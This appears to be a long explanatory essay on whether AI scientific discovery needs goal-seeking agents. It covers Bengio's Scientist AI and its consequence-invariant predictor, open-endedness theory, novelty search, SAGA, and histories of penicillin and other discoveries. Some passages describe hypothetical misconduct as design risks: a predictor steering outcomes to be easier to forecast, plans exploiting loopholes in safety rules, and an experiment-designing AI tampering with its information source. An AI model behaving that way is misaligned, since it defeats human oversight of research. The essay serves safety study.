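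*A case for AI alignment being difficult* suggests a connection between the two kinds of goal. How far ahead and how widely a system must plan depends on the problem. Proving a hard theorem may take a long time but involves almost nothing outside the prover, while exploring space takes many years and involves much of the world. But training may find general methods most easily, so a system that plans its own thoughts well might also come to plan about the world and care about it. That would be a side effect of how developers find such systems, and research could still be possible without it.

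Research projects often last for years, so the goal of completing one can resemble a lasting goal. Ngo suggested that an AI could still pursue a goal for a task without having a lasting one. He imagined an AI that is excellent at running experiments and finding patterns in the data over hours or days, but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month because nobody trained it to remember. A laboratory could get a lot of work out of such a system if its scientists kept track of what the project was for.

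## A formal model of research without an agent

Ngo's forgetful AI would still have a goal for days at a time. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors think research can be done with less agency than that. Their 2025 paper on Scientist AI includes a model of experimental science in which the AI predicts, calculates and makes suggestions, while people take all the actions.

### The research cycle

Bengio and colleagues describe discovery as a cycle that begins with data. Scientist AI finds theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability, so rival theories remain under consideration until an experiment distinguishes between them. Another program, the experiment generator, suggests experiments likely to do this. People carry out the experiments, in a laboratory or a simulation, and add the results to the data. Scientist AI then updates the probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

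The probabilities change by Bayes' rule. Each theory's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the probability it gave the observed result, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one. If there are only two theories, both equally probable at first, and one gave the result a probability of 90% and the other 10%, their new probabilities are 90% and 10%.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI to screen the suggested experiments for danger. They expect a version specialised in one field would often be enough, since most investigations stay within one field.

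### How much an experiment would teach

The generator scores an experiment by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the competing theories that it would bring. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certainty has none. If the theories have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives two equivalent formulas for the expected gain. One is the current uncertainty about the theories minus the average uncertainty about them after the result. The other is the current uncertainty about the result minus the average uncertainty about it that would remain if the right theory were known. A good experiment is therefore one whose result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the right theory. A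 very noisy measurement teaches little because its result is hard to predict even with the right theory.

Suppose the electrolyte team has two equally likely theories for its 55-fold shortfall: the sample was poor, or the ions move in an unexpected way. That is one bit of uncertainty. The team could make a purer sample and see whether it conducts much better. Say the chance that it does is 0.9 if the old sample was poor and 0.1 if it was not. Either result leaves the team 90% sure of one theory, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the experiment provides about 0.53 bits of information.

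Pressing the old pellet harder might be a weaker test, with a "yes" chance of 0.6 under one theory and 0.4 under the other. Either result leaves the team only 60% sure, with 0.97 bits of uncertainty remaining, so the test provides about 0.03 bits of information. If repeats were independent, the team would need about 25 on average to become as sure as one run of the stronger test makes it.

The score ignores the time and money each experiment takes. If a purer sample takes 30 days and each pressing takes one, the 25 repeats finish five days sooner. Peirce's argument for starting with tests that need fewer resources would favor the repeats. A laboratory could account for time by dividing each experiment's bits by the days it takes.

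### More experiments than anyone can list

The team can do these calculations by hand when there are only two experiments to choose from. In practice, it could vary the composition, grinding, temperature and much else, which gives too many combinations to list.

Bengio and colleagues would therefore build the generator as a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a neural network that builds an object piece by piece, such as a molecule atom by atom or an experiment setting by setting. Developers train it so that its chance of producing an object is proportional to that object's score. With expected information gain as the score, the generator would suggest the purer sample about 18 times as often as the harder pressing, whereas an ordinary optimiser would suggest the purer sample every time. Variety is useful when the scores are estimates and a laboratory can run several experiments at once.

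Training the generator takes a great many scores, and working out each one exactly means averaging over every theory and every possible result. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues propose a second network that estimates the score from a description of the experiment. It learns from simulated examples, which take three steps to make:

1. Draw a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
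2. Draw a theory relevant to that experiment, according to the theories' current probabilities.
3. Draw a result, according to the chances that this theory gives to each one.

Scientist AI then supplies the probability of that result under the chosen theory and its overall probability. The network learns to predict the logarithm of their ratio.

For the purer sample, suppose we draw the poor-sample theory and a "yes". The chance of a "yes" was 0.9 under that theory and 0.5 overall, so the example's value is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. If we draw the same theory and a "no", the value is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Under this theory, a "yes" comes up nine times in ten, so the average is 0.53, the same as before. A network that learns the average value of many such examples has learned the expected information gain.

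Both networks can learn all this before any laboratory work begins. The generator does maximise a score, but that score comes from Scientist AI's predictions rather than from real-world outcomes.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Scoring experiments one at a time can fail completely. Suppose the team wants to know whether longer heating raises or lowers a pellet's conductivity, and thinks the two equally likely. An assistant has made two pellets, heated one for longer, and labeled them 0 and 1 by coin toss. Experiment A is to look in the assistant's notebook for the label of the longer-heated pellet. Experiment B is to measure both pellets and see which label conducts better.

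The notebook doesn't record conductivity. The measurement might show that pellet 1 conducts better, but without the notebook nobody knows whether pellet 1 was heated longer. Each experiment alone yields 0 bits about the theories, and the two together yield 1 bit, which settles the question.

In symbols, A reveals a random bit R, and B reveals the exclusive-or of R and T, which is 0 when the two bits match and 1 when they differ. T is 0 if longer heating helps and 1 if it harms. On its own, B's result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever theory is true, but taking its exclusive-or with R cancels R and leaves T.

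A program that scores each experiment separately gives both zero and has no basis for choosing either. It must look ahead and score them as a pair to find their value. Cases like this are common, since calibrating an instrument may reveal nothing about a theory and still make the next measurement readable. Looking ahead soon takes a lot of computation, though. A thousand possible experiments make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and there are many more plans in which later experiments depend on earlier results, as they did for Soares's biologist.

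Looking ahead is a form of planning, so the example supports the view that good research needs planning, but only the kind that ends when the calculation ends.

Bengio and colleagues accept that asking Scientist AI for plans could still bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, even though its training never rewarded it for reaching goals. Picking plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward, and a plan that meets a difficult goal may do so through a loophole in the safety rules. Reading a notebook and measuring two pellets is harmless, but a project that requires planning far ahead needs the kind of output that worries them.

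### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In the summer of 2026, LawZero published a much fuller account of the predictor inside Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

In this proposal, every record in the training data would be either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proof, or a statement that someone made. A published claim that a crystal conducts well would be recorded as "these researchers claimed that the crystal conducts well", and the predictor would estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the researchers made it. The aim is for the predictor to learn from human writing without imitating the people who wrote it. This also allows its estimates to differ from the current scientific consensus.

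Their central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Developers may train it to forecast the consequences of an answer, but they may not favour a version because they liked those consequences. They may not even pick the version whose forecasts proved most accurate in use, because a predictor could score well by giving answers that make the world easier to predict.

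Formally, the requirement is a symmetry in which exchanging two futures that were equally likely beforehand must not change how training proceeds. The same definition applies to a finished predictor. For example, suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that published forecasts can influence. A predictor whose forecasts pushed the number to +5 from both sides would break the symmetry, because it would treat +5 differently from −5 for no reason in the data. However, a predictor that pushed the number towards zero would satisfy the definition, because swapping positive and negative leaves zero unchanged. The paper acknowledges that the definition doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

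The main theorem bounds the chance of having a dangerous predictor at any point in training. A predictor is dangerous if it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a safety filter in place. The chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with about the same error, times the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

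The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but nobody can compute either quantity directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and consequence-invariant training does not favour such errors. In their example, serious harm occurs only if a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent chance of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, because a single blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors.

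The result also requires neutral data and starting probabilities, and a filter good enough to make even a perfect predictor safe. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

### Where the actions go

The predictor takes no actions. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, searches databases, runs simulations and calls other tools. It must make its choices by explicit criteria that people can audit. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of the specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues grant that the whole system may be an agent even when the predictor is not.

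This complicates the claim that some discoveries need an AI that pursues a goal internally. Even if a machine had to direct the research, the rules for doing so could be in the code instead of in the trained network, which nobody can read. That works as long as people can write those rules down. "Run the experiment with the most bits per day" is easy to audit. "Do whatever the predictor expects a great chemist would do next" is just as short, but an auditor who reads it learns very little about where the research will go.

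### Objections to the model

The right theory may not be among those the AI is comparing. Suppose the two theories again put the chance of a "yes" at 0.9 and 0.1, but the true chance is 0.7. If 20 repeats produce 14 yeses, Bayes' rule favours the first theory by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one. Hardly any uncertainty is left between the two, so the expected information gain of another test is almost zero and the generator is unlikely to suggest one. But the first theory predicted about 18 yeses and gave only about a 1% chance of 14 or fewer, so a good scientist would suspect that the right theory was missing.

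The 2026 paper requires that a correct theory be among the candidates. To justify this, it includes every theory that people could express in language, mathematics or code, and treats shorter theories as more probable at the start. But a real system can compare only theories that have been proposed. In this design, a trained component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the data. A routine check for surprising results could trigger a new search without needing a goal. It is unknown whether the Explainer could then propose something as new as the equivalence principle.

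The Explainer also bears on Byrnes's argument that inventing ideas requires choosing what to think about next. It would learn which statements are worth considering, but it would be trained to improve its predictions, not to produce results in the world. If it worked well on unfamiliar problems, it would show that a machine can learn to direct its thoughts without having goals for the outside world.

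People must still choose the question, because information gain counts every bit equally, whether it concerns the life of a battery or the exact shape of the grains in a discarded pellet. The team makes the score useful by deciding which theories it wants to tell apart. The cycle also has no step for Dewey's case, in which doing the research changes the question.

Bengio and colleagues accept that feeding outputs back turns an oracle into an agent, as the script did with the chemist's oracle. To prevent this, they want each query to start with no memory of earlier ones. But the research cycle carries information from one round to the next through the growing body of data. If a robotic laboratory ran every suggestion automatically, the whole arrangement would be an agent with the goal of reducing uncertainty. The 2025 paper describes a related danger, that an AI designing experiments might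 tamper with the source of its information. It proposes excluding such experiments and having the AI treat its own computations as outside the world it models.

The cycle is not an agent, mostly because people decide whether to run the next experiment and whether the question is still worth asking. Those people may also be the slowest part of the cycle. The model doesn't include time, so it cannot show whether human-directed tools would be too slow to transform science.

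A plan that people follow affects the world through them. Bengio and colleagues also accept this, and agree that it would be worrying if the AI had goals. They suggest training the AI not to have goals, and asking it to predict what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. For most scientific questions, this condition doesn't change the answer, because a prediction doesn't affect, for example, how well a crystal conducts.

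Forecasts about research itself are harder because they can affect the outcome. If a trusted oracle gave a family of electrolytes a 90% chance of success, laboratories might invest in it and make the forecast come true. A 10% forecast might also come true, because laboratories might stay away. Accuracy alone therefore can't determine which forecast the oracle should give. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in LawZero's design, the scaffold makes this choice, not the predictor. The people who write the scaffold's rules would then be deciding which line of research succeeds, though at least they would be doing so openly.

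### What people have built and tested

The 2026 paper reports no trained system. It lists requirements for the software that sorts facts from statements, but gives no finished algorithm. Its accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and it leaves tests of its assumptions to future work. The 2025 paper gives no results from running the research cycle, though some of its building blocks are in use, including GFlowNets and specialised predictors such as AlphaFold.

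The cost of a full system is uncertain. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. But under the 2026 design, LawZero would have to train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model.

Other researchers have tested whether ordinary language models can already do some of the calculations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether the models' probabilities agree with one another, which Scientist AI's training is meant to ensure. If a model gives each of two theories a probability of 0.5, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, its direct estimate for "yes" should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Potash asked seven models questions like this, requesting each probability in a separate conversation.

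GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points of consistency on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies typically equivalent to about 7 to 9 points near the middle of the scale, and these persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol's average error against the true probabilities was about four times its average inconsistency.

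Filbry and colleagues tested language models on the cycle of choosing an experiment, seeing the result and updating. They used a guessing game about animals and ProteinWorld, in which a model classifies proteins by choosing experiments from a fixed list. The proteins are invented so that the model cannot rely on memory. The models generally broke Bayes' rule, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. With those aids, they stayed consistent over more than ten results.

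That is good evidence that machines can do the updating. But ProteinWorld supplies the list of possible classes, so it does not test whether a model can generate a theory that nobody has listed. Both studies also used ordinary language models, so neither tests whether LawZero's training would produce a predictor without goals.

LawZero has meanwhile begun to work on agents itself. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, describes agentic extensions of Scientist AI as a direction of the organisation's current research. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that the world wants agents. He reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 paper does not prove this and leaves the safety of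 agents built on the predictor to future work.

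## Open-endedness theory and the case for self-directed novelty

The research cycle in Scientist AI can choose experiments, but it has no step for changing the question. A small field of computer science studies open-endedness, the property of systems that keep producing new things without a fixed target. The field grew partly out of attempts to imitate biological evolution. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines this property and argues that any superhuman AI must have it.

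### A definition with an observer in it

In their definition, a system produces a series of outputs, and an observer studies them in order and tries to predict the later ones. The observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

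Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict:

For every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability means that seeing more of the series makes any given later output easier to predict:

For every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Hughes and colleagues give the informal example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose her error equals how many papers ahead she is predicting, so that ℓ(t, T) = T − t. After three papers, her error is 1 for the fourth, 2 for the fifth and 3 for the sixth, so the work is novel. Reading the fourth paper cuts her error for the sixth from 3 to 2, so the work is also learnable.

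A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned how the dots are distributed, her remaining errors are pure chance and there is nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to channels with different, arbitrary patterns, each switch may surprise her, but the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one, so the series is novel but not learnable.

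What counts as interesting depends on how the observer measures error. The student, for example, will probably ignore a paper's font and concentrate on its method. The definition doesn't require outputs to be true or useful, and Hughes and colleagues warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics might pursue obscure theorems. The definition also doesn't require the surprises to grow by any minimum amount. Errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy the novelty condition forever, though the differences would eventually be too small for anyone to notice.

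Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to three existing systems, with people as the observers.

| System | Its outputs | Why they are novel | Why they are learnable | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Successive versions of its Go strategy | It finds winning moves that professionals would rarely play | People who study its play get better against it | It only plays Go |
| AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks | The agent at successive stages of training | It keeps gaining skills | Training favours tasks it is ready to learn, so its skills build in an order people can follow | Novelty starts to level off after about a month of training |
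| POET, a program that evolves simulated agents together with their terrains | Pairs of agents and terrains | Random changes create new terrains | Each change is small, so a terrain resembles its ancestors | Novelty will run out once the agents can cross every terrain the program can generate |

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaGo, while an average player would stop learning from it once its style became too strange. All three systems also work in environments that people designed, and they stop mostly because of the limits of those environments.

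### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

By definition, an artificial superhuman intelligence can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Hughes and colleagues infer that it must be open-ended, since people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. But the definition doesn't imply this, so it remains a conjecture. If discovery is one of the tasks, the AI must be better at it than we are, but it need not keep surprising us forever, just as a chess program can beat every human player without ever changing.

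Their next argument, which is closer to a proof, concerns foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as language models. If a model has learned the patterns in a fixed dataset, an observer could in principle learn them too. The model's outputs would then be like the static, with nothing new in them except chance. This follows from the definition, but only for an observer who can model the whole dataset. People can't, and Hughes and colleagues accept that a model may look open-ended to a person if the subject is broad enough. A person reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order would also find it open-ended, until she began to forget the earlier articles.

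They also concede that the dataset isn't really fixed, because developers retrain models on new data. And they grant that a model's output depends on its prompt, so in principle the model could keep recombining ideas if something outside it checked which combinations were valid.

Finally, Hughes and colleagues conjecture that further training on passively collected data is unlikely to make a model open-ended, because open-endedness is "fundamentally an *experiential* process". The system has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what its observer has come to believe. A model could learn to do this from a fixed dataset only if the dataset showed how ideas develop, and people seldom record that neatly. They argue only that collecting such a dataset in advance would be inefficient. They expect faster progress from a system that, as in the scientific method, makes hypotheses, tests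 them and builds on the results.

Later systems have mostly supported the concession about outside checks. In AlphaEvolve (2025), for example, a language model rewrites programs and a fixed test scores them. The system has found new mathematical results. Developers also now train language models partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the conjecture about passive data no longer describes how the leading models learn. None of this shows that any system will keep producing novelty forever, because no finite run could show that.

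### The case against fixed objectives

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose work Hughes and colleagues build on, argue that aiming at a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you have to push your fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. They call a problem like this deceptive because a score for closeness to the goal leads the search the wrong way. The stepping stones to a solution may not resemble the solution at all.

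Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze, each controlled by a small neural network. An ordinary evolutionary program kept the networks whose robots finished nearest the exit and made altered copies of them. In a deceptive maze, this fills the population with robots stuck in dead ends close to the exit. Novelty search instead kept the networks whose robots finished far from where other robots, past and present, had finished.

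In the harder of two mazes, the ordinary program found the exit in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search found it in 39. Both always succeeded in the easier maze, but the ordinary program needed about 56,000 trials on average, while novelty search needed about 18,000. Novelty search also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved for walking.

Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is not a panacea. It worked in the maze partly because they defined novelty by where the robot finished. A robot can finish in only a limited number of places, so a program that looks for new ones will eventually reach the exit. But there are vastly more possible electrolytes than places in a maze, most of them are useless, and testing one takes days or months.

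*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the broader argument that scoring progress towards an objective helps less the more ambitious the objective is. A chemist can tell whether a small change to a recipe has improved conductivity, but will find it much harder to tell whether a result is a step towards a battery unlike any that exists.

Picbreeder is their best-known example of discovery without a target. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes it as an online community where users evolve images and can continue evolving one another's. A user picks an image she likes, the program generates variations, and she picks again. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 images by more than 1,000 users over seven years. Stanley himself started from a picture that looked like an alien's face, which nobody trying to make a car would have chosen,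 and bred it into a picture of a car as the eyes turned into wheels.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, then set images from the site as targets for the same evolutionary algorithm, which failed to reproduce them. They argue that the algorithm cannot be to blame, because it had already produced those images when people were choosing without those targets. Even the close matches tended to be brittle and patched together.

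These results suit people who want AI to explore for itself, but they also undermine a common argument for agency, that discoveries come from persistently pursuing them. Soares argued that a system must keep re-aiming at the same target to finish a long task, yet in the harder maze the program that aimed at the exit nearly always failed. The two views are compatible because that program did no planning. It favoured whichever robots were nearest the exit at the time, whereas a robot with a map would move away from the exit when the route required it. Lehman and Stanley's argument applies when nobody knows in advance which steps lead to the goal, which is often the case in open-ended research.

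Novelty search, too, is a search tool rather than an agent. Its fixed measure of success is novelty, much as AM, a mathematics program of the 1970s, followed built-in rules about what was interesting. Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot that could reach the maze's exit, and they checked whether they had one, so the success of novelty search in the maze doesn't show that research can do without someone who pursues a goal.

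### Whether open-endedness requires an agent

An open-ended system can include people. The laboratory in Hughes and colleagues' example consists of human scientists, and it would be just as open-ended if they used AlphaFold. The research cycle in Scientist AI could also be open-ended, since it learns from each experiment and the people in it can change the question. So even if discovery has to be open-ended, that requirement applies to people and machines together, and the machines need not meet it alone.

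Picbreeder already works this way, with a program generating variations and people choosing the ones they like. Hughes and colleagues mention it as a possible way for people to guide open-ended AI. They also discuss using a "proxy observer", a model inside the system that estimates what people would find new and interesting and directs the search accordingly. A proxy observer would take over part of the steering and could be much faster than asking people, but the definition of open-endedness doesn't require one.

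The definition also gives a reason not to let the machine get too far ahead of human understanding. If its outputs become too complex for people to understand, earlier outputs stop helping them predict later ones, and the system is no longer open-ended for them. Science might still advance faster than people can follow, since a hospital can use a drug whose workings nobody understands, but scientists would then find it hard to judge where the research should go next.

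### SAGA, a system that revises its own objectives

A search tool can have a clear purpose but the wrong measure of success. In the electrolyte project, for example, the filters would have rejected most known electrolytes. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, an agentic research system that tries to correct such mistakes by changing its objectives as it works.

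SAGA has two loops. The inner loop searches for candidates that score well on the current objectives. In the outer loop, one language-model agent examines the results and reports what is wrong with them, and another proposes new objectives or changes the weights of the old ones. A third looks up suitable methods and writes a program to score each new objective. Then the search runs again. In co-pilot mode, scientists review both the analysis and the new objectives. In semi-pilot mode they review only the analysis, and in autopilot mode they review neither.

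Du and colleagues tried SAGA on five kinds of design:

- antibiotics
- nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system
- DNA sequences that switch genes on in one type of cell
- magnets and superhard materials
- processes for separating chemical mixtures

In the antibiotic task, the inner loop alone found molecules with high predicted activity that made poor drugs. On autopilot, SAGA detected that activity conflicted with drug-likeness, and that many of its best molecules contained chemical groups the body tends to break down. It added objectives for drug-likeness and metabolic stability, and more of its molecules then passed the chemists' criteria. The instructions already included a request for good drug-likeness, which SAGA turned into a score. The metabolic stability objective came more from SAGA itself.

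SAGA had no access to the eleven evaluation criteria while it ran. But four of them (predicted activity, novelty, toxicity and the absence of known antibiotic structures) closely match the objectives it started with, so the evaluation was only partly independent.

The laboratory tests were a better check. Four of the 28 compounds suppressed more than 80% of the growth of *E. coli* at 128 micrograms per millilitre, with the help of a chemical that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. Only one of the four had minimal toxicity to human cells at the concentration it needed, the full 128 micrograms per millilitre. Its structure is unlike any known antibiotic's, and Du and colleagues present it as a starting point that needs to become more potent. Three of the 24 nanobodies bound their target. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (p = 0.03), which no single standard measure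 did, though three is a very small number to judge by.

People played a large part in the antibiotic result. Human experts chose the compounds to test from obtainable molecules similar to SAGA's designs, and one of the two batches came entirely from co-pilot runs. The results for DNA, materials and chemical processes are based only on computer models.

In those computer evaluations, autopilot often did about as well as the modes with human help. For superhard materials it was comparable on all five measures, although for chemical processes the results varied more with less human involvement. This counts against the claim that such discoveries require the AI itself to do the pursuing, since scientists who could revise every objective did just as well. It better supports the claim about speed, because human review seems to have added little to the quality of the results. But the comparison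 doesn't show how much time autopilot saved, and in the drug and nanobody work, making and testing the candidates would still take as long.

People still write SAGA's overall goal and can add background and specific requirements. In these experiments they also supplied the starting objectives and chose the search method for each task. SAGA can change how it measures progress towards the goal but not the goal itself, and it can stop once it rates its candidates as good enough. It therefore isn't open-ended in the formal sense. If a battery chemist's question changed during the work, she would have to rewrite the goal herself.

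Du and colleagues also point out that SAGA needs objectives a computer can check, and that people often fix the kind of solution in advance. If someone asked SAGA only for a drug to cure a certain disease, it could not yet decide whether to look for a small molecule or a nanobody.

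## Persistence, luck and anomalies in the history of discovery

Many famous discoveries began with a result nobody was seeking and depended on someone who kept investigating it. These stories are a common reason for thinking that an AI scientist would have to be an agent.

Stories of discovery tend to conflate noticing an anomaly, judging that it is worth pursuing, and sometimes continuing to pursue it while colleagues say it is a waste of time. An anomaly here is a result that was unexpected given current theory or the plan of the experiment. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn, who observed scientists analysing data, similarly distinguished noticing an anomaly from focusing on it. One way to see where persistence matters is to imagine that the scientists in each case had an oracle that had read everything published by then and could calculate well, but did nothing until asked a question.

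### Penicillin

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, came back from holiday to a bench full of old culture plates. Mould had contaminated one, and no bacteria were growing near the mould. *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* (Sand, 2019) quotes a biographer's list of the accidents that led to this observation. The weather had to be cool and then warm. Fleming had already looked at the plate, seen nothing interesting and thrown it in a tray of disinfectant, where it happened to stay dry. He looked again only because a former colleague visited and he wanted to show him some plates.

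An oracle could not have helped with Fleming's plate, because nobody would have known to ask about it. But a predictor that flagged unusual plates in camera images might have done better than Fleming on his first look.

Fleming grew the mould and, according to *Alexander Fleming*, a short history of the discovery, found its product effective and nontoxic. He published in 1929 but could not purify it. According to Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used it in 1930 to cure eye infections in newborn babies. Paine did not publish his results, and for most of a decade hardly anyone tried to make a medicine from the mould. An oracle could have made a real difference here, because a doctor in 1930 who asked it which substances killed bacteria without harming people would probably have found penicillin on the list, based on Fleming's paper alone.

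Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, describes what happened instead. Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across the paper and proposed to his supervisor, Howard Florey, that they isolate the compound. The team infected eight mice with a deadly streptococcus and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the other four were alive. (Gaynes dates this to May 1939, but the National WWII Museum's *Penicillin Fact Sheet* (2017) and the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* both give 1940, which fits better with publication that August.)

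The first patient, a policeman, improved within a day, but the penicillin ran out and he died a few weeks later. The team had by then turned its laboratory into a small factory. British companies were too busy with the war to take over, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley carried the mould to the United States. Researchers there found a better broth to grow it in, a strain from a mouldy cantaloupe that made six times as much penicillin, and a way of growing it in deep tanks. The United States did not have enough penicillin to treat one patient in 1941, but by September 1943 it had enough for the Allied forces.

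An oracle might have suggested the broth or the tanks, but people had to keep the work going through four years of shortages. Yet Florey said the team began out of scientific interest and never thought about suffering humanity, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ernst Boris Chain*. An AI system that kept to that original goal could have stopped once it had a purified powder.

Gaynes also describes a company in Delft, in the occupied Netherlands, that began looking for penicillin in 1943 with only Fleming's paper as a guide. It tested 18 strains of mould and found a good one. In the summer of 1944, someone gave the company's adviser a Swiss medical journal containing a long article on the Allies' methods, which the company's scientists used to isolate their drug. The article helped them much as an oracle AI would have, but they already had a goal.

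### Two results that looked like faults

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories were preparing a large radio antenna for astronomy and found more noise in it than they could explain. The excess was about what an object 3.5 degrees above absolute zero would give off, and it came equally from every direction. They spent months looking for a fault, and removed a pair of pigeons and their droppings from the antenna. The noise was the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe.

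Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, notes that the physicist George Gamow had predicted the cosmic microwave background about two decades earlier, and that Penzias and Wilson made sense of their result only after they contacted other physicists. An oracle could have made that connection at once, but Penzias and Wilson had to trust their measurement enough to ask about it. Edward Ohm, another Bell engineer, had found a similar excess with the same antenna in 1961 and attributed it to the uncertainty in his figures.

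Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson's persistence mostly went into checking their equipment. The cosmic microwave background would probably have been found without it, because a group at Princeton was already building an instrument to look for the radiation.

In 1982 Dan Shechtman fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese, and they made a pattern with five-fold symmetry. A theorem of crystallography rules this out for any structure that repeats at regular intervals, as every known crystal did. The obvious explanation was twinning, in which ordinary crystals grow together and produce a pattern with a symmetry that none of them has alone. Shechtman checked for twins and found none, but he did not get the result into print until late 1984. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, rejected it for the rest of his life. The alloy was a quasicrystal, which is orderly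 but never repeats exactly, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in 2011.

Bisht and colleagues argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the result for disagreeing with its training data. That is a guess, and experiments on how language models respond to anomalies are better evidence. An oracle's answer would also have depended on the question. A sensible oracle in 1982, asked whether the pattern was a new kind of order or just twinning, would have favoured twinning, because that was nearly always right. But a researcher could instead have asked what would produce the pattern if it was *not* twinning, and the oracle could have drawn on existing work to answer. The mathematician Roger Penrose had already published tilings that are orderly without repeating, and in the same year the crystallographer Alan Mackay showed what sort of diffraction pattern one would give. So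 an oracle could have supplied the theory, but the researcher would have had to believe the measurement first.

### Ulcers and messenger RNA

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, kept seeing bacteria in stomach samples from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Specialists believed that no bacteria lived in the stomach. Yaqub attributes Warren's success partly to his profession, since pathologists examine samples by a fixed routine whatever the current theory. Software that reads images could also follow such a routine.

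Barry Marshall, a young doctor, treated one such patient successfully with an antibiotic and then tried to grow the bacteria. He assumed they belonged to a group that grows in two days, so the laboratory threw away any plate that was still blank after 48 hours. After months of this, someone left the plates in the incubator for five days over Easter, and the bacteria grew. An oracle that knew about the blank plates would surely have suggested waiting longer, which takes almost no effort.

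Luck could not make specialists accept that bacteria cause ulcers. Marshall had so much trouble convincing them that he drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis. Their doubts were partly reasonable, because most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer, and Marshall did not get one either. Clinical trials eventually showed that killing the bacteria stopped ulcers from coming back. Antibiotics became the recommended treatment about ten years after the bacteria first grew in the lab, on culture plates left over the Easter weekend.

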